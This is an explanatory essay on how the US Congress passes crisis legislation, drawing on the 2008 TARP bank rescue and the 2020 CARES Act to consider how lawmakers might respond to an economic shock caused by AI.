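# How governments legislate in sudden economic crises, and what the record implies for AI shocks

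## How a crisis changes the way laws are made

Crisis legislation is law that a legislature proposes and passes within days or weeks in response to a sudden economic emergency, skipping most of the usual committee work. The United States Congress has passed two very large examples this century: a bank rescue in October 2008, and aid to households and companies in March 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic closed much of the economy. An AI shock is a rapid economic disruption that artificial intelligence causes, either through lost jobs and wages or through a collapse in the value of AI investments. If one came suddenly, Congress would probably respond much as it did in 2008 and 2020, so the record of those years is a good guide to what such a law would look like and what people could usefully write beforehand.

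### The ordinary path of a bill, and the short one

A US bill normally spends most of its time in committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) sets out the usual steps. A member introduces the bill, and it goes to the committee that covers its subject. The committee may hold hearings, where agencies, industries and citizens' groups testify about the proposal's strengths and weaknesses. It then holds a markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments. If a majority agrees, the committee sends the bill to the full chamber, often with a written report that explains each provision and includes a cost estimate, normally from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan budget analysts. The House and the Senate must then pass identical text before the President can sign it, and ending debate on a contested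 bill in the Senate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes.

No rule requires Congress to do all of this. A bill can advance without a hearing. Most bills that reach the House floor go through a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate can set aside most of its rules by "unanimous consent", which means that no senator objects. These shortcuts mostly serve minor business. *Unorthodox Lawmaking, Unorthodox Rulemaking* (Gluck, O’Connell and Po, 2015) counted 42 bills, including one to name a bridge, that became law in under a month during the Congress of 2013 and 2014. Twenty-nine of them passed by unanimous consent. In an emergency, Congress uses the same shortcuts to pass very large laws.

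The main pandemic law, the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security (CARES) Act, shows how much of the usual legislative process Congress can skip in a crisis. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, introduced a first version on 19 March 2020. ProPublica's *S.3548*, a log of action on that version, lists one hearing, on 3 June, 68 days after the President had signed the final law. The Senate put the negotiated text into an unrelated House bill about a tax on expensive health plans. The Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House, so using an existing House bill saves time. According to the Congressional Record's *Middle Class Health Benefits Tax Repeal Act of 2019* (2020), senators agreed to consider only two amendments. One was the entire text of the new law. The other, which would have capped unemployment benefits at a worker's former wage, failed with 48 votes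 for and 48 against, because it needed 60. The Senate then passed the bill by 96 votes to 0. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, said senators had packed "weeks or perhaps months of legislative process into 5 days".

Two days later the House passed the bill by voice vote, so no record shows how each member voted. The Eno Center for Transportation's *House Clears $2+ Trillion Coronavirus Aid Package for President's Signature* explains that many members could not get back to Washington and did not want to appear absent on a key vote. CBO's director did not give Congress a preliminary cost estimate until 16 April, 20 days after the signing (Swagel 2020, *CBO Estimates $1.8 Trillion Increase in Deficit From CARES Act*).

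### Two delays, and when the clock starts

Economics textbooks such as OpenStax's *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal Policy* split the delay in a government's response into the time it takes to notice a recession, pass a bill, and get the programme running. Two measures are enough for crisis laws. The enactment lag is the time from the start of a shock to the signing of a law to address it. The delivery lag is the time from the signing to the arrival of money or help.

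Suppose layoffs begin on 1 March, the President signs a relief law on 25 March, and the offices that pay benefits need five weeks to change their computer systems and send the first payments. The enactment lag is 24 days and the delivery lag is 35, so a worker who lost a job on the first day waits 59 days for a payment. If Congress had worked twice as fast, the worker would still have waited 47 days.

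Timothy Massad ran the Treasury's 2008 rescue programme from 2010. Two weeks before the CARES Act became law, his main practical advice to Congress, in *Coronavirus pandemic* (2020), was to choose policies that officials could carry out quickly. In 2008, putting capital into banks on broad, common terms had proved much faster than buying their mortgage assets, because each asset needed a valuation. Some of the pandemic money did move quickly. Federal spending in April 2020 reached $976 billion, more than two and a half times the April 2019 figure, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2020* (2020). But some people may still have waited a long time, which a national total would not show.

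The table gives the main dates of the two crises. The recession dates come from the *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements* of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation whose committee decides when US recessions begin and end. The announcements also show when the committee made each decision. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budgetary Effects of Laws Enacted in Response to the 2020 Coronavirus* (2020) gives the costs of the pandemic laws, measured as additions to the federal deficit over 2020–2030. The date of the Treasury's 2008 request comes from *H.R. 3997* (2008), a Senate policy committee's notice about the bank rescue bill.

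| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2007 | A US recession begins |
| 15 September 2008 | The investment bank Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy |
| 19 September 2008 | The Treasury Secretary announces the need for a law to buy $700 billion of distressed assets |
| 29 September 2008 | The House rejects the bill |
| 3 October 2008 | The House passes a revised bill and the President signs it |
| 1 December 2008 | NBER announces that a recession began in December 2007 |
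| June 2009 | The recession ends |
| February 2020 | The economy peaks and a recession begins |
| 6 March 2020 | First pandemic law: $8 billion, mainly for health |
| 18 March 2020 | Second law: $192 billion, including paid sick leave |
| 27 March 2020 | CARES Act: $1,721 billion |
| April 2020 | The recession ends |
| 24 April 2020 | Fourth law: $483 billion, mainly for small businesses and health care |
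| 8 June 2020 | NBER announces that the economy peaked in February |

In seven weeks of 2020, Congress passed four laws with a combined cost of about $2.4 trillion. In both crises it acted before NBER had declared a recession, by about two months in 2008 and ten weeks in 2020. It moved after events that everyone could see (a large bankruptcy and a falling stock market in 2008, closed workplaces in 2020) and was evidently not waiting for the official statistics.

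The enactment lag depends on the starting point. The bank rescue became law 18 days after the Lehman bankruptcy, but about ten months after the recession began. The shorter figure is fairer for a law about a banking panic, but it overstates how quickly Congress responds to economic trouble in general. A shock without a single triggering event like the Lehman bankruptcy might not lead to a quick law at all.

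### Speed, drafting, lobbying and delegation

Who benefits from a crisis law and how well it works depend heavily on how fast it comes, who writes it, who lobbies for changes, and how much it leaves officials to decide. Haste can make each of these better or worse.

A law passed slowly can arrive after the crisis has ended. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of a tax cut that advisers proposed to John F. Kennedy in 1960 to counter that year's recession. Kennedy recommended it to Congress in 1962, and Congress passed it in 1964, three years after the recession had ended. Massad argued in March 2020 that when information is poor it is better to do too much than too little. But laws passed quickly can contain errors that a hearing might have caught, and those errors may persist. The Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* warns that institutional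 changes tend to become entrenched, even when governments make them hastily. Gluck and colleagues cite scholars who think that financial laws written in response to a crisis are particularly poor. That claim is hard to test because no one can observe the law that Congress would have written calmly for the same emergency.

In a crisis, drafting passes from committees to a small group of party leaders, their staff and the executive branch. Such a group can strike a bargain quickly, and Schumer claimed that the CARES Act was better because Democrats had refused to accept the first, one-party draft. But drafters tend to pay less attention to how the text might be used later. In the clearest example from Gluck and colleagues, Congress passed its authorization of military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, without sending it through the foreign relations committees. That short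 text became the legal basis for nearly all later US counterterrorism policy, and Congress had almost certainly not thought about most of those uses. With only days to write, drafters also have a strong reason to use existing text. That is the main attraction of a pre-drafted measure, meaning a bill, plan or programme design that someone writes before the crisis in which it is to be used, whether or not a legislature has enacted it.

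A rushed timetable probably favours interest groups that already know the people negotiating the bill. It leaves all groups less time to organise, which could protect the bill from lobbying, but skipping hearings also denies outsiders a chance to object in public. Leaders who need votes quickly may also have to offer concessions to get them. The 2008 rescue passed with many largely unrelated tax breaks, according to Posner and Vermeule's *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009). Lobbying also continues after the President signs the bill. Massad warned that if front-line officials must judge case by case who gets help, businesses and elected politicians will press them to favour particular recipients.

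Delegation is a legislature's grant of power to officials to decide matters that the law leaves open. The law professors Posner and Vermeule think that broad delegation is practically inevitable in a serious crisis, because the public demands action and legislators, who know that they do not understand the situation, "hand the reins to the executive and hope for the best". On what they call the Madisonian view, by contrast, the executive may act only after public debate and with authority from Congress, apart from stopgap measures until Congress meets. Delegation lets officials change course as facts come in, which is very useful in a panic, but it also means that Congress may not know what it is committing to. The Congressional Budget Office (2008) told the House that it could not give a meaningful estimate of the bank rescue bill's cost, because the Treasury would be free "to purchase any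 financial asset at any price".

Legislatures can limit the power they delegate in a crisis, even when some delegation is inevitable. Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, traced three laws that followed terrorist attacks in the United States and Britain and found that in every case the executive got substantially less power than it had asked for. Urgency gave opponents leverage too, because a government that needs a law quickly has to make concessions to pass it. The study covers only three laws and excludes economic emergencies, but it is a reason to compare the powers officials requested with those they received before concluding that a crisis law gave them unlimited discretion.

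### Tools that governments can prepare

Several devices can shorten the delays or limit the damage from haste.

Unemployment insurance (UI) is the joint federal and state system that pays US workers part of their former wage after they lose a job. The replacement rate is the benefit as a share of previous earnings. UI ordinarily excludes the self-employed and people with too short a work history, but Congress temporarily covered both groups in 2020.

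An automatic stabilizer is a tax or benefit that supports incomes in a downturn without a new vote. Unemployment insurance is one, and so is the income tax, because people owe less when their earnings fall. Stabilizers avoid the delay of passing a law but not the delay of delivering the money, because someone still has to process benefit claims.

A trigger is a measured condition that switches a policy on or off. A law might, for example, add 13 weeks of unemployment benefits in any state where the unemployment rate passes 6.5 per cent, and withdraw them when the rate falls back. The choice of statistic matters because a trigger does nothing for people whose losses barely change it.

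A sunset is a date on which a law or programme ends unless the legislature renews it. For example, the CARES Act added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, with a sunset of 31 July 2020. A sunset guards against entrenchment only to the extent that legislators seriously reconsider the law when they vote on renewing it. Congress eventually made permanent most of the provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act that were due to lapse in 2005. A date fixed in advance can also cut off help while the emergency continues.

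Standby authority is a power already in law that officials may use only when stated conditions are met. In 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, used a 1932 statute to lend to failing firms while Congress was still arguing. Such powers save time, but they can outlast their purpose. The Heritage Foundation (2023) has proposed a two-year limit on any emergency a President declares.

### Three forms of AI shock

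The phrase "AI shock" covers situations that would put very different pressures on a legislature.

If AI caused mass layoffs within months, unemployment offices would receive a great many claims at once, much as they did in 2020. The emergency would be visible, and Congress could respond with a familiar program, unemployment insurance. But the politics could differ, because companies that replaced staff with AI might report higher profits. Layoffs could then rise without the kind of market crash that helped push the House to reverse its vote in 2008. Many workers laid off in 2020 could also expect to return to their old employers, while workers replaced by AI may have no job to return to, so benefits that expire quickly would suit them poorly.

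Displacement spread over years, though rapid compared with that from past technologies, could eliminate as many jobs as a sudden shock without ever producing a week in which Congress felt that it had to act. Employers might hire fewer people or close one office at a time. The enactment lag could then run to years, and a trigger tied to the national unemployment rate might never fire, because new jobs in some places would offset losses in others.

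A collapse of AI investment would resemble 2008 more than 2020. The damage would start with the value of AI companies, data centres and the loans that paid for them. It could happen because AI had disappointed investors, even if it had replaced few workers. A fall in share prices alone mostly hurts shareholders. Crisis legislation becomes an issue if lenders face losses so large that they stop lending to everyone else, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve would then ask Congress for power.

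## The 2008 bank rescue: writing and passing the law

Two Treasury officials had written down most of the ideas in the October 2008 bank rescue six months before Congress passed it. The Treasury did not send their plan to Congress because it expected Congress to refuse. The case gives some idea of how a plan written in advance can help with a crisis law, and what work remains when the crisis comes.

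### The "Break the Glass" memo

Henry Paulson, who had run the investment bank Goldman Sachs, became Treasury Secretary in July 2006 and told his staff to prepare for a financial crisis. Swagel (2009), in *The Financial Crisis*, describes those years from inside the department. Staff considered events such as a terrorist attack, a massive power cut or the failure of a large financial firm, and sketched broad responses, knowing that the details would depend on the event.

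The planning became more specific after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in mid-March 2008 and the Federal Reserve financed its sale to J. P. Morgan. Phillip Swagel, then the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy, and his colleague Neel Kashkari wrote a memo on what to do if banks ran short of capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors and lenders lose anything. The memo went through more than a dozen versions in March and April as they discussed it with others at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. They called it "Break the Glass", after the fire alarms that people use only in an emergency.

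The memo listed four options. The government could buy the mortgage-related assets that were losing value on banks' books. It could insure those assets, so the Treasury would bear further losses. It could buy shares in the banks, which would add capital directly. Or it could refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans, so fewer homeowners would default and the assets built on their loans would recover.

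Swagel and Kashkari had in mind a $500 billion fund. Outside economists had estimated that US financial institutions would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities, and the two officials thought a mix of asset purchases, share purchases and new private investment would roughly offset those losses. The fund was presumably larger than the losses because a dollar spent on a bank's assets adds much less than a dollar to its capital.

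The memo was far from a bill, so it was a pre-drafted measure only in the loosest sense. Kashkari later described it as ten pages with "No details, just concepts" (quoted in McCormick 2023, *Break the Glass*).

### Why the Treasury did not ask in April

All four options needed a vote of Congress, and Swagel saw no prospect of one. The economy was still growing in April, and the tax rebates that Congress had approved in February were only starting to reach households. He could not imagine Congress giving a Treasury Secretary such a fund, and found it even harder to imagine Congress creating one and leaving it unused. Paulson and Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, could ask only when they could say that the financial system was on the verge of collapse, and by then it might be too late. In *Bank Capital, Phase 1*, three other Treasury officials of the time, Jester, Nason and Norton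 (2018), add the fear that a refusal by Congress might set off the collapse that the fund was meant to prevent.

This is plausible, but the Treasury never tested it. The closest evidence comes from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that guaranteed a large share of US mortgages. In the autumn of 2006, Paulson tried and failed to get a law giving their regulator more power. On 13 July 2008, with both companies' share prices falling, he asked for those powers again, along with authority to buy the companies' securities until the end of 2009, limited only by the ceiling on federal debt. Congress passed the law in 17 days.

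The comparison is imperfect, since some White House staff had also opposed the 2006 attempt. Still, it suggests that Swagel was too pessimistic in one respect, because Congress did grant a very large power that the Treasury said it might never need. But Congress did so only when investors were already selling, and only for two well-known companies. A general fund for unnamed banks, requested while markets were calm, would have been much harder to defend.

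The Treasury could not see the danger clearly either, so even officials with a crisis plan ready could not have told Congress when they would need it. In March the Federal Reserve had begun lending to investment banks, and Treasury officials thought this had removed the risk of another sudden collapse. Conditions seemed to improve for several months that spring. In February the department's economists had predicted that unemployment would reach 5.5 to 6 per cent by the end of the year, or 6.5 per cent or more if financial markets did worse than expected; it reached 7.2 per cent.

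### The three-page request

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve lent to the insurer AIG to keep it from failing. Losses on Lehman's debt pushed the share price of a large money market fund below $1, a level investors had treated as guaranteed. Investors withdrew about $200 billion from money market funds in two weeks. These funds were major buyers of commercial paper, the short-term debt that large companies use to cover everyday costs, and some companies told the Treasury they were worried about making payroll.

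On Wednesday Paulson told his staff that the response had to be simple, overwhelming and explicitly approved by Congress. He ruled out stretching an existing law to find the money. Staff worked late with the Federal Reserve and returned to the options in the spring memo. On Thursday evening Paulson and Bernanke met congressional leaders, and on Saturday 20 September the Treasury sent Congress its draft bill.

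The Treasury Department's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) is about three pages long. It would have let the Secretary buy mortgage-related assets from any financial institution headquartered in the United States, on whatever terms he chose, for two years. He could have held up to $700 billion of them at a time. Section 8 provided that his decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency". The Los Angeles Times' *Bailout tab* called this "spectacularly wide leeway". Swagel says the Treasury meant the text as a starting point, not a demand, but he came to think that sending something so sparse was a mistake.

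The Treasury asked for only the first of the memo's four options. Swagel argues that House Republicans would have seen buying bank shares as nationalisation and none would have voted for it, while Democrats would not have passed such an unpopular bill alone. Jester and colleagues put more weight on Paulson's own views. He disliked government ownership of private companies and feared that talk of it would frighten investors. He also believed that asset prices would rise as soon as the government announced it had money to buy. The two accounts are broadly compatible, but both come from people with a stake in the decision, and Swagel concedes that his will look defensive.

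A revised draft circulated a day later. In *Proposal to Allow Treasury to Buy Mortgage-Related Assets to Address Financial Instability*, Congressional Research Service analysts Murphy and Webel (2008) compared it with the first. The revision applied federal procurement rules to contracts with asset managers and included some help for struggling homeowners. Most importantly, it let the Treasury buy any other financial instrument if the Secretary, in consultation with the Federal Reserve's chairman, thought the purchase necessary for financial stability.

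That clause later allowed the Treasury to switch to buying bank shares. Swagel argues that the Treasury's first draft would have allowed this too, because shares in a company that makes mortgages are related to mortgages. But the draft covered only instruments issued on or before 17 September 2008, and a bank that needs capital has to issue new shares. The draft would therefore probably have ruled out the policy that the Treasury adopted about three weeks later.

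### What Congress added

Christopher Dodd and Barney Frank, the Democrats who chaired the main Senate and House committees, also made demands. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2008) told clients that Democrats wanted pay limits at companies that sold assets to the government, and power for bankruptcy courts to change the terms of individual mortgages. Dodd also wanted 20 per cent of any profit to go to affordable housing. The final law included a mild form of the pay limits but neither of the other two demands. It sends the proceeds to the Treasury's general fund to reduce the public debt.

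Negotiators reached a deal with the leaders of both parties late on 27 September, a week after the request. The table compares the request with the law the President signed, the U.S. *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008*, which created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP).

| Subject | Treasury request, 20 September | Act, 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| What the Treasury could buy | Mortgages and related instruments issued by 17 September 2008 | Mortgages and related instruments issued by 14 March 2008, plus any other instrument needed for stability, with written notice to Congress |
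| Money | $700 billion at once | $700 billion in instalments |
| Courts | No review | A section on judicial review replaces the ban |
| Reports to Congress | After three months, then twice a year | Within 60 days, then every 30 days, and after each $50 billion committed |
| Prices paid | No duty to publish | Public within two business days |
| Oversight bodies | None | A board of five senior officials, a special inspector general and a congressional panel |
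| Executive pay | No limits | Some limits for banks that sell assets |
| Taxpayers' share of a recovery | Only through the assets themselves | Warrants in most selling firms as well |
| Homeowners | No provision | A plan to reduce foreclosures on mortgages that the Treasury acquires |

The instalments were a weaker check on spending than they appear. A House bulletin of 28 September, also titled *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008), says the Treasury would get $250 billion immediately and $100 billion more once the President certified a need. For the remaining $350 billion, the President had to send Congress a report on how the Secretary planned to use it. Under the U.S. Code's *12 USC 5225*, Congress could stop this last instalment only if a resolution of disapproval became law within 15 days. The President could veto such a resolution, so opponents would probably have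 needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

The pay limits depended on how a bank sold its assets. If the Treasury bought assets directly from a bank and took a meaningful stake in it, the bank's five best-paid executives could not receive "golden parachutes" (large payments on leaving), and the bank had to be able to recover bonuses based on false figures. If a bank sold more than $300 million of assets, mainly through auctions, the Act banned only new contracts that promised golden parachutes.

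The warrants caused more technical trouble because they fitted badly with the Treasury's planned reverse auctions, in which sellers compete to offer the lowest price. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a set price, and Congress wanted taxpayers to gain if a rescued bank recovered. Swagel explains that if a mortgage security is worth $10 and the Treasury also demands warrants worth $2, the bank will ask for $12. Because one bank's warrants are worth more than another's, the lowest bid no longer identifies the cheapest security. He says warrants tied to the asset would have avoided the problem, but congressional staff insisted on warrants in the firm.

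### Defeat and passage

On Monday 29 September the House rejected the negotiated bill by 228 votes to 205. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2008) already included the pay limits, the instalments, judicial review and the special inspector general, so a lack of safeguards cannot fully explain the defeat. Every member's seat was up for election five weeks later, and polls showed little public support for rescuing banks. Swagel accepts that the Treasury did too little to explain the plan to the public. It concentrated on the members of Congress whose votes it needed, while most Americans had not yet felt the crisis in their daily lives.

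The S&P 500 share index fell 8.8 per cent that day, its largest one-day fall since the crash of October 1987, and investors lost more than $1 trillion.

The Senate then put a revised version into H.R. 1424, an unrelated House bill about insurance for mental illness. The new version temporarily raised the limit on federal deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000 and added tax breaks for businesses, energy producers and individuals. Provisions unrelated to the rescue added an estimated $150 billion to the cost. The Senate passed the 451-page bill on 1 October by 74 votes to 25. The House passed it on 3 October by 263 to 171, and President George W. Bush signed it that day.

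The bill would have passed on 29 September if twelve members had switched sides, and four days later it received 58 more votes than it had the first time. The market fall and the Senate's additions came so close together that it is impossible to tell from the totals which of them changed members' votes. The higher deposit insurance addressed the emergency, because depositors were nervous after the collapse of two large banks, Washington Mutual and Wachovia. The tax breaks did not, which suggests that Senate leaders did not trust fear alone to win enough votes.

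The Dow Jones index lost 18 per cent in the week after the bill passed. Swagel thinks the way officials sought the law may have deepened the recession. To move Congress, Paulson and Bernanke had to warn of economic disaster, first to its leaders in private and then in public testimony on 23 and 24 September. Families and companies heard the warning too, and then watched Congress initially reject the bill. Swagel thinks spending would probably have frozen anyway as more financial firms weakened. But if Congress will act only once officials can truthfully say that disaster is close, their request for help will itself cause alarm.

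### Did the memo speed up the law?

The rescue became law 18 days after Lehman's bankruptcy. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve spent the first five days deciding what to ask Congress for, and Congress took the other 13 to settle what it would approve. The memo could be useful mainly in those first five days.

The plan drafted that spring probably helped. McCormick says it "formed the bones" of TARP, and the sequence of events fits that. When Treasury staff sat down on the night of 17 September, they had already argued through the main choices with the Federal Reserve, and by the next evening Paulson and Bernanke could go to Congress together with a single proposal. Without that earlier work they might have needed several more days, while money market funds were losing billions of dollars a day. It is impossible to be sure, because people in the financial markets had been pressing the Treasury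 to buy bad assets before Swagel and Kashkari wrote anything, and Paulson might have chosen that approach in September without a memo.

The memo may still have influenced the law even though the Treasury dropped three of its four options, because the final Act had room for all four. The Act required the Treasury to offer insurance for troubled assets if it set up a purchase programme. It also encouraged the refinancing of mortgages, and its clause on other financial instruments covered bank shares. The memo may have had nothing to do with some of this, since members of Congress had their own reasons to want help for homeowners. The link is more direct for bank shares. Officials had spent the spring comparing alternatives, so they knew what they might need if asset purchases failed. Jester and colleagues had doubts about relying only on purchases, and so thought it important that any law give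 the Treasury broad authority.

The memo was much less help with the thirteen days in Congress, because it covered only concepts. Swagel advises academics who want the government to "force" banks to do something to name, in their next sentence, the section of US law that allows it. His own memo had a similar gap. The Treasury did not have a bill ready with rules on reporting, audits and court review, so Congress had to supply them in a week. The Treasury also had no working auction, and advisers told officials that they would probably have to wait until December to run even test auctions. The terms on which the Treasury would buy bank shares went from barely begun to finished in four days in October.

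Officials could have drafted much of this in April without asking Congress. A fuller bill might still have lost on 29 September, since the defeated version had most of the safeguards. But it would have spared the Treasury the fight over Section 8 and left more of that first week for details such as the warrants. A full bill would have been harder to keep secret than a ten-page memo, and a leaked plan for a $500 billion bank rescue could have started a panic.

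### What the extra days improved

Congress and the Treasury made nearly all the useful changes by 28 September. The most valuable, the power to buy other financial instruments, came within a day of the first draft. The rules on contracts show how redrafting could produce a sensible compromise. The first draft let the Treasury ignore the laws on public contracts. The second applied the federal procurement rules. The Act let the Secretary waive particular rules in urgent cases but required him to explain each waiver to Congress within seven days.

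Oversight became much stricter, and Treasury staff were soon predicting that more people would oversee TARP than run it. Some of it was less independent than it sounds, because the Secretary sat on the board that reviewed his decisions, although he could not chair it. Vermeule found that governments got less power than they had asked for after terrorist attacks. The bank rescue fits that pattern only partly, because the Treasury accepted far more supervision than it had proposed but gained the power to buy a much wider range of assets.

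Some changes made the law worse. To prevent "unjust enrichment", the Act required the Secretary to stop firms from selling him an asset for more than they had paid for it. The rule was clearly aimed at speculators, but Swagel points out that it also discouraged hedge funds from buying assets from banks before the programme opened and selling them to the Treasury later. Those purchases would have taken bad assets off banks' books sooner, which was the purpose of the law. He says that congressional staff would not listen. They may have deliberately put fairness ahead of speed, but a hearing with people who traded these securities would at least have made the drawback clear.

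Market conditions worsened during the thirteen days, but not all of that can be attributed to the debate. The Treasury could not have spent the money as planned on 20 September, because its auctions were months away. If Congress had passed the three-page text that weekend, the Treasury would have had $700 billion, no way to buy mortgage assets quickly, and doubtful authority to buy new bank shares instead.

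## The 2008 bank rescue: how the power was used and who gained

On 14 October 2008, eleven days after the rescue became law, the Treasury announced that it would put as much as $250 billion of the $700 billion into bank shares. On 12 November, Paulson said it would not buy mortgage assets. In December, the Treasury began lending to car makers from the same fund, after Congress had failed to pass a bill to help them.

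### How a bank share became a "troubled asset"

The Treasury was able to switch to buying bank shares because a clause from its second draft expanded the Act's definition of a troubled asset to include "any other financial instrument" whose purchase was needed for stability. The instrument itself did not have to be troubled, so newly issued shares in a healthy bank qualified.

Posner and Vermeule call the legal basis for buying bank shares "unassailable". Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, say that Congress authorized share purchases "almost as an afterthought" and that the power is hard to spot in the text. Both descriptions seem right, because the power was very broad but a member of Congress who had spent two weeks hearing about mortgage assets could easily have missed it.

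The Treasury had no working auction in October, but Calomiris and Khan point out that the Act's own conditions also discouraged asset purchases. If the Treasury had owned mortgages, it would have had to decide how much relief to give borrowers, under instructions to maximize help for homeowners while weighing the cost to taxpayers. If it had insured assets, it would have had to charge a premium that covered the expected losses, which would have removed the subsidy weak banks needed. Buying bank shares avoided both problems and came with the fewest conditions, so the conditions Congress added to protect homeowners and taxpayers probably helped push the Treasury towards it.

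Under the Capital Purchase Program, the Treasury bought preferred stock, a type of share that pays a fixed dividend and ranks ahead of ordinary shares if the bank fails. Banks paid 5 per cent a year for five years and 9 per cent after that. They also gave the Treasury ten-year warrants to buy ordinary shares worth 15 per cent of its investment. Nine large institutions, which together held 55 per cent of US bank assets, took the first $125 billion, reportedly under pressure from the Treasury. By the end of 2009, 707 institutions had received $205 billion.

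The terms were generous. Three weeks earlier, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway had bought preferred stock in Goldman Sachs that paid 10 per cent and came with warrants equal to the whole investment. The Congressional Budget Office estimated, based on what private investors would have charged, that $64 billion of the first $247 billion paid out was a subsidy. Between 10 and 14 October the share prices of the first nine recipients rose by 34 per cent, while the S&P 500 rose by 11 per cent.

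The Treasury also let the banks keep paying dividends to ordinary shareholders, so some money could leave banks that were supposedly short of capital. It wanted healthy banks to join so that joining would not mark a bank as weak, and those banks would not accept limits on dividends. Calomiris and Khan think this was a poor bargain, because share prices already showed that investors considered Citigroup much weaker than JP Morgan Chase.

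Smaller banks had to apply. Regulators screened the applications and the Treasury made the final decision, but the Treasury at first gave regulators little guidance on judging whether a bank was viable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, later reviewed more than 500 approved cases. In 66 of them, the bank had missed the financial guidelines, had an unsatisfactory rating or was under a formal enforcement order. Of these, 39 per cent later missed at least one dividend payment to the Treasury, compared with 20 per cent of all participants. The Federal Reserve's inspector general concluded that detailed written procedures would have made the reviews more consistent. Those procedures did not depend on which banks got into trouble, so officials could have written them before the crisis.

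### The car-maker loans

The White House asked Congress for a law letting the Treasury support failing car makers, but Congress did not pass one. In December 2008 and January 2009 the Treasury lent them rescue money anyway, relying on the Act's definition of a financial institution. That definition covers "any institution, including, but not limited to" banks, insurers and similar firms, if it operates under US law and has significant US operations.

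Courts often read a general phrase in a list as covering only things like the named examples. Posner and Vermeule argue that car makers qualify even under this reading, because they lent money to customers on a larger scale than many banks did. They also argue that Congress's failure to pass the bill proves little, since members may have thought the Treasury already had the power. That account of members' thinking is hard to believe, because the White House is unlikely to have asked for a law that it was sure it did not need. Their argument is more defensible as a legal matter, because the Supreme Court has not treated rejected bills consistently. It relied heavily on them when it interpreted a statute in a tobacco case in 2000, but dismissed the same kind of argument in a wetlands case a year later.

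Critics said the loans to carmakers showed Congress had written a blank cheque. Posner and Vermeule reply that everyone already knew the power was broad. But members had debated a banking panic in October, and their refusal to help carmakers in December made no practical difference.

### Did Congress have a choice?

Posner and Vermeule think episodes like this follow a pattern. They borrow their theory from Carl Schmitt, a Weimar-era German jurist who argued that legislatures "come too late" to a crisis. Before a crisis, legislators have little reason to prepare, because nobody knows who will benefit from a law about a future emergency and so no group pushes for it. Once the crisis begins, a body with hundreds of members and two chambers cannot manage events that change daily. Public pressure also removes Congress's usual option of doing nothing. The executive's proposal is the only one everyone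 has in front of them, and congressional leaders fear the blame if they block it.

The executive still has to make concessions, as Vermeule had found after terrorist attacks. Posner and Vermeule summarize the pattern as the executive asking to take three steps forward and Congress letting it take two. In 2008 Congress pushed back a good deal on the Treasury's request, but the Treasury still gained enormous new power compared with what the law allowed in August.

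They oppose the Madisonian view that Congress can still deliberate usefully in an emergency. In that view, members bring local knowledge and different opinions, the Senate slows down hasty bills from the House, and the courts can review what the executive does.

The Senate's behaviour in 2008 is hard to reconcile with this. Its leaders brought their vote forward to pressure the House, and won support with additions such as a tax break for makers of wooden arrows. The House's initial rejection looks more Madisonian, but it may have been partly an accident. Paul Ryan, a Republican who voted for the bill, said his colleagues' first choice was to vote against it and have it pass anyway.

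Other parts of the record fit the Madisonian view better. The Treasury asked for authority and waited for it, whereas after the September 2001 attacks the Bush administration had claimed that the President could override some statutes. Posner and Vermeule attribute the difference to Bush's loss of popularity and credibility, which suggests that a weak president has to bargain more.

Posner and Vermeule's claim that legislators have "no real choice" is too strong. *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* describes how, in September 2008, one of its two authors suggested to a senior congressional staff member that Congress invite economists to testify about other ways to design the rescue. Many economists were willing, and the testimony could have been arranged very quickly. The staff member explained that Democrats expected to win the coming election and did not want to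 be responsible for a plan of their own or be seen to oppose Paulson's. Congress therefore had time for at least some expert testimony and chose to do without it. Posner and Vermeule would probably answer that political fear is one of the constraints they describe, but the strength of that constraint depends on when the next election is.

Posner and Vermeule's theory is also hard to prove wrong. They say it would have failed if Congress had rejected the rescue altogether or had run the asset purchases through its own committees. Few people expected either, so the fact that neither happened supports the theory only modestly. Its most useful prediction for future crises is that legislatures will not prepare for them. Calomiris and Khan conclude that the country should decide how to design bank aid before the next crisis, and Posner and Vermeule's argument explains why Congress might not do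 so.

### Campaign money, connections and aid

Economists have studied whether banks influenced the vote in Congress and the Treasury's later choice of which banks to help.

Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2009), in *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis*, studied the House vote of 3 October. They calculated each member's average campaign contributions per election cycle since 1993 from finance, insurance and real estate. Members who received one standard deviation more (a typical gap between members) were 6 percentage points more likely to vote yes. The link held after allowing for the member's ideology, contributions from other industries and the share of constituents who worked in finance. The mortgage default rate in a member's district had no significant link with the vote, although it had strongly predicted which Republicans supported a housing law that July.

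Contributions and votes may be linked because banks give money to politicians who already agree with them. To test this, Mian and colleagues looked at 24 members who were not running again and so had no further use for campaign money. Among them, past contributions had no link with the vote. This fits the idea that money influences members who need it for re-election. But 24 people is a small group, and retiring members also had no angry voters to fear, which may have affected their votes regardless of donors. The three economists are cautious about calling the link causal.

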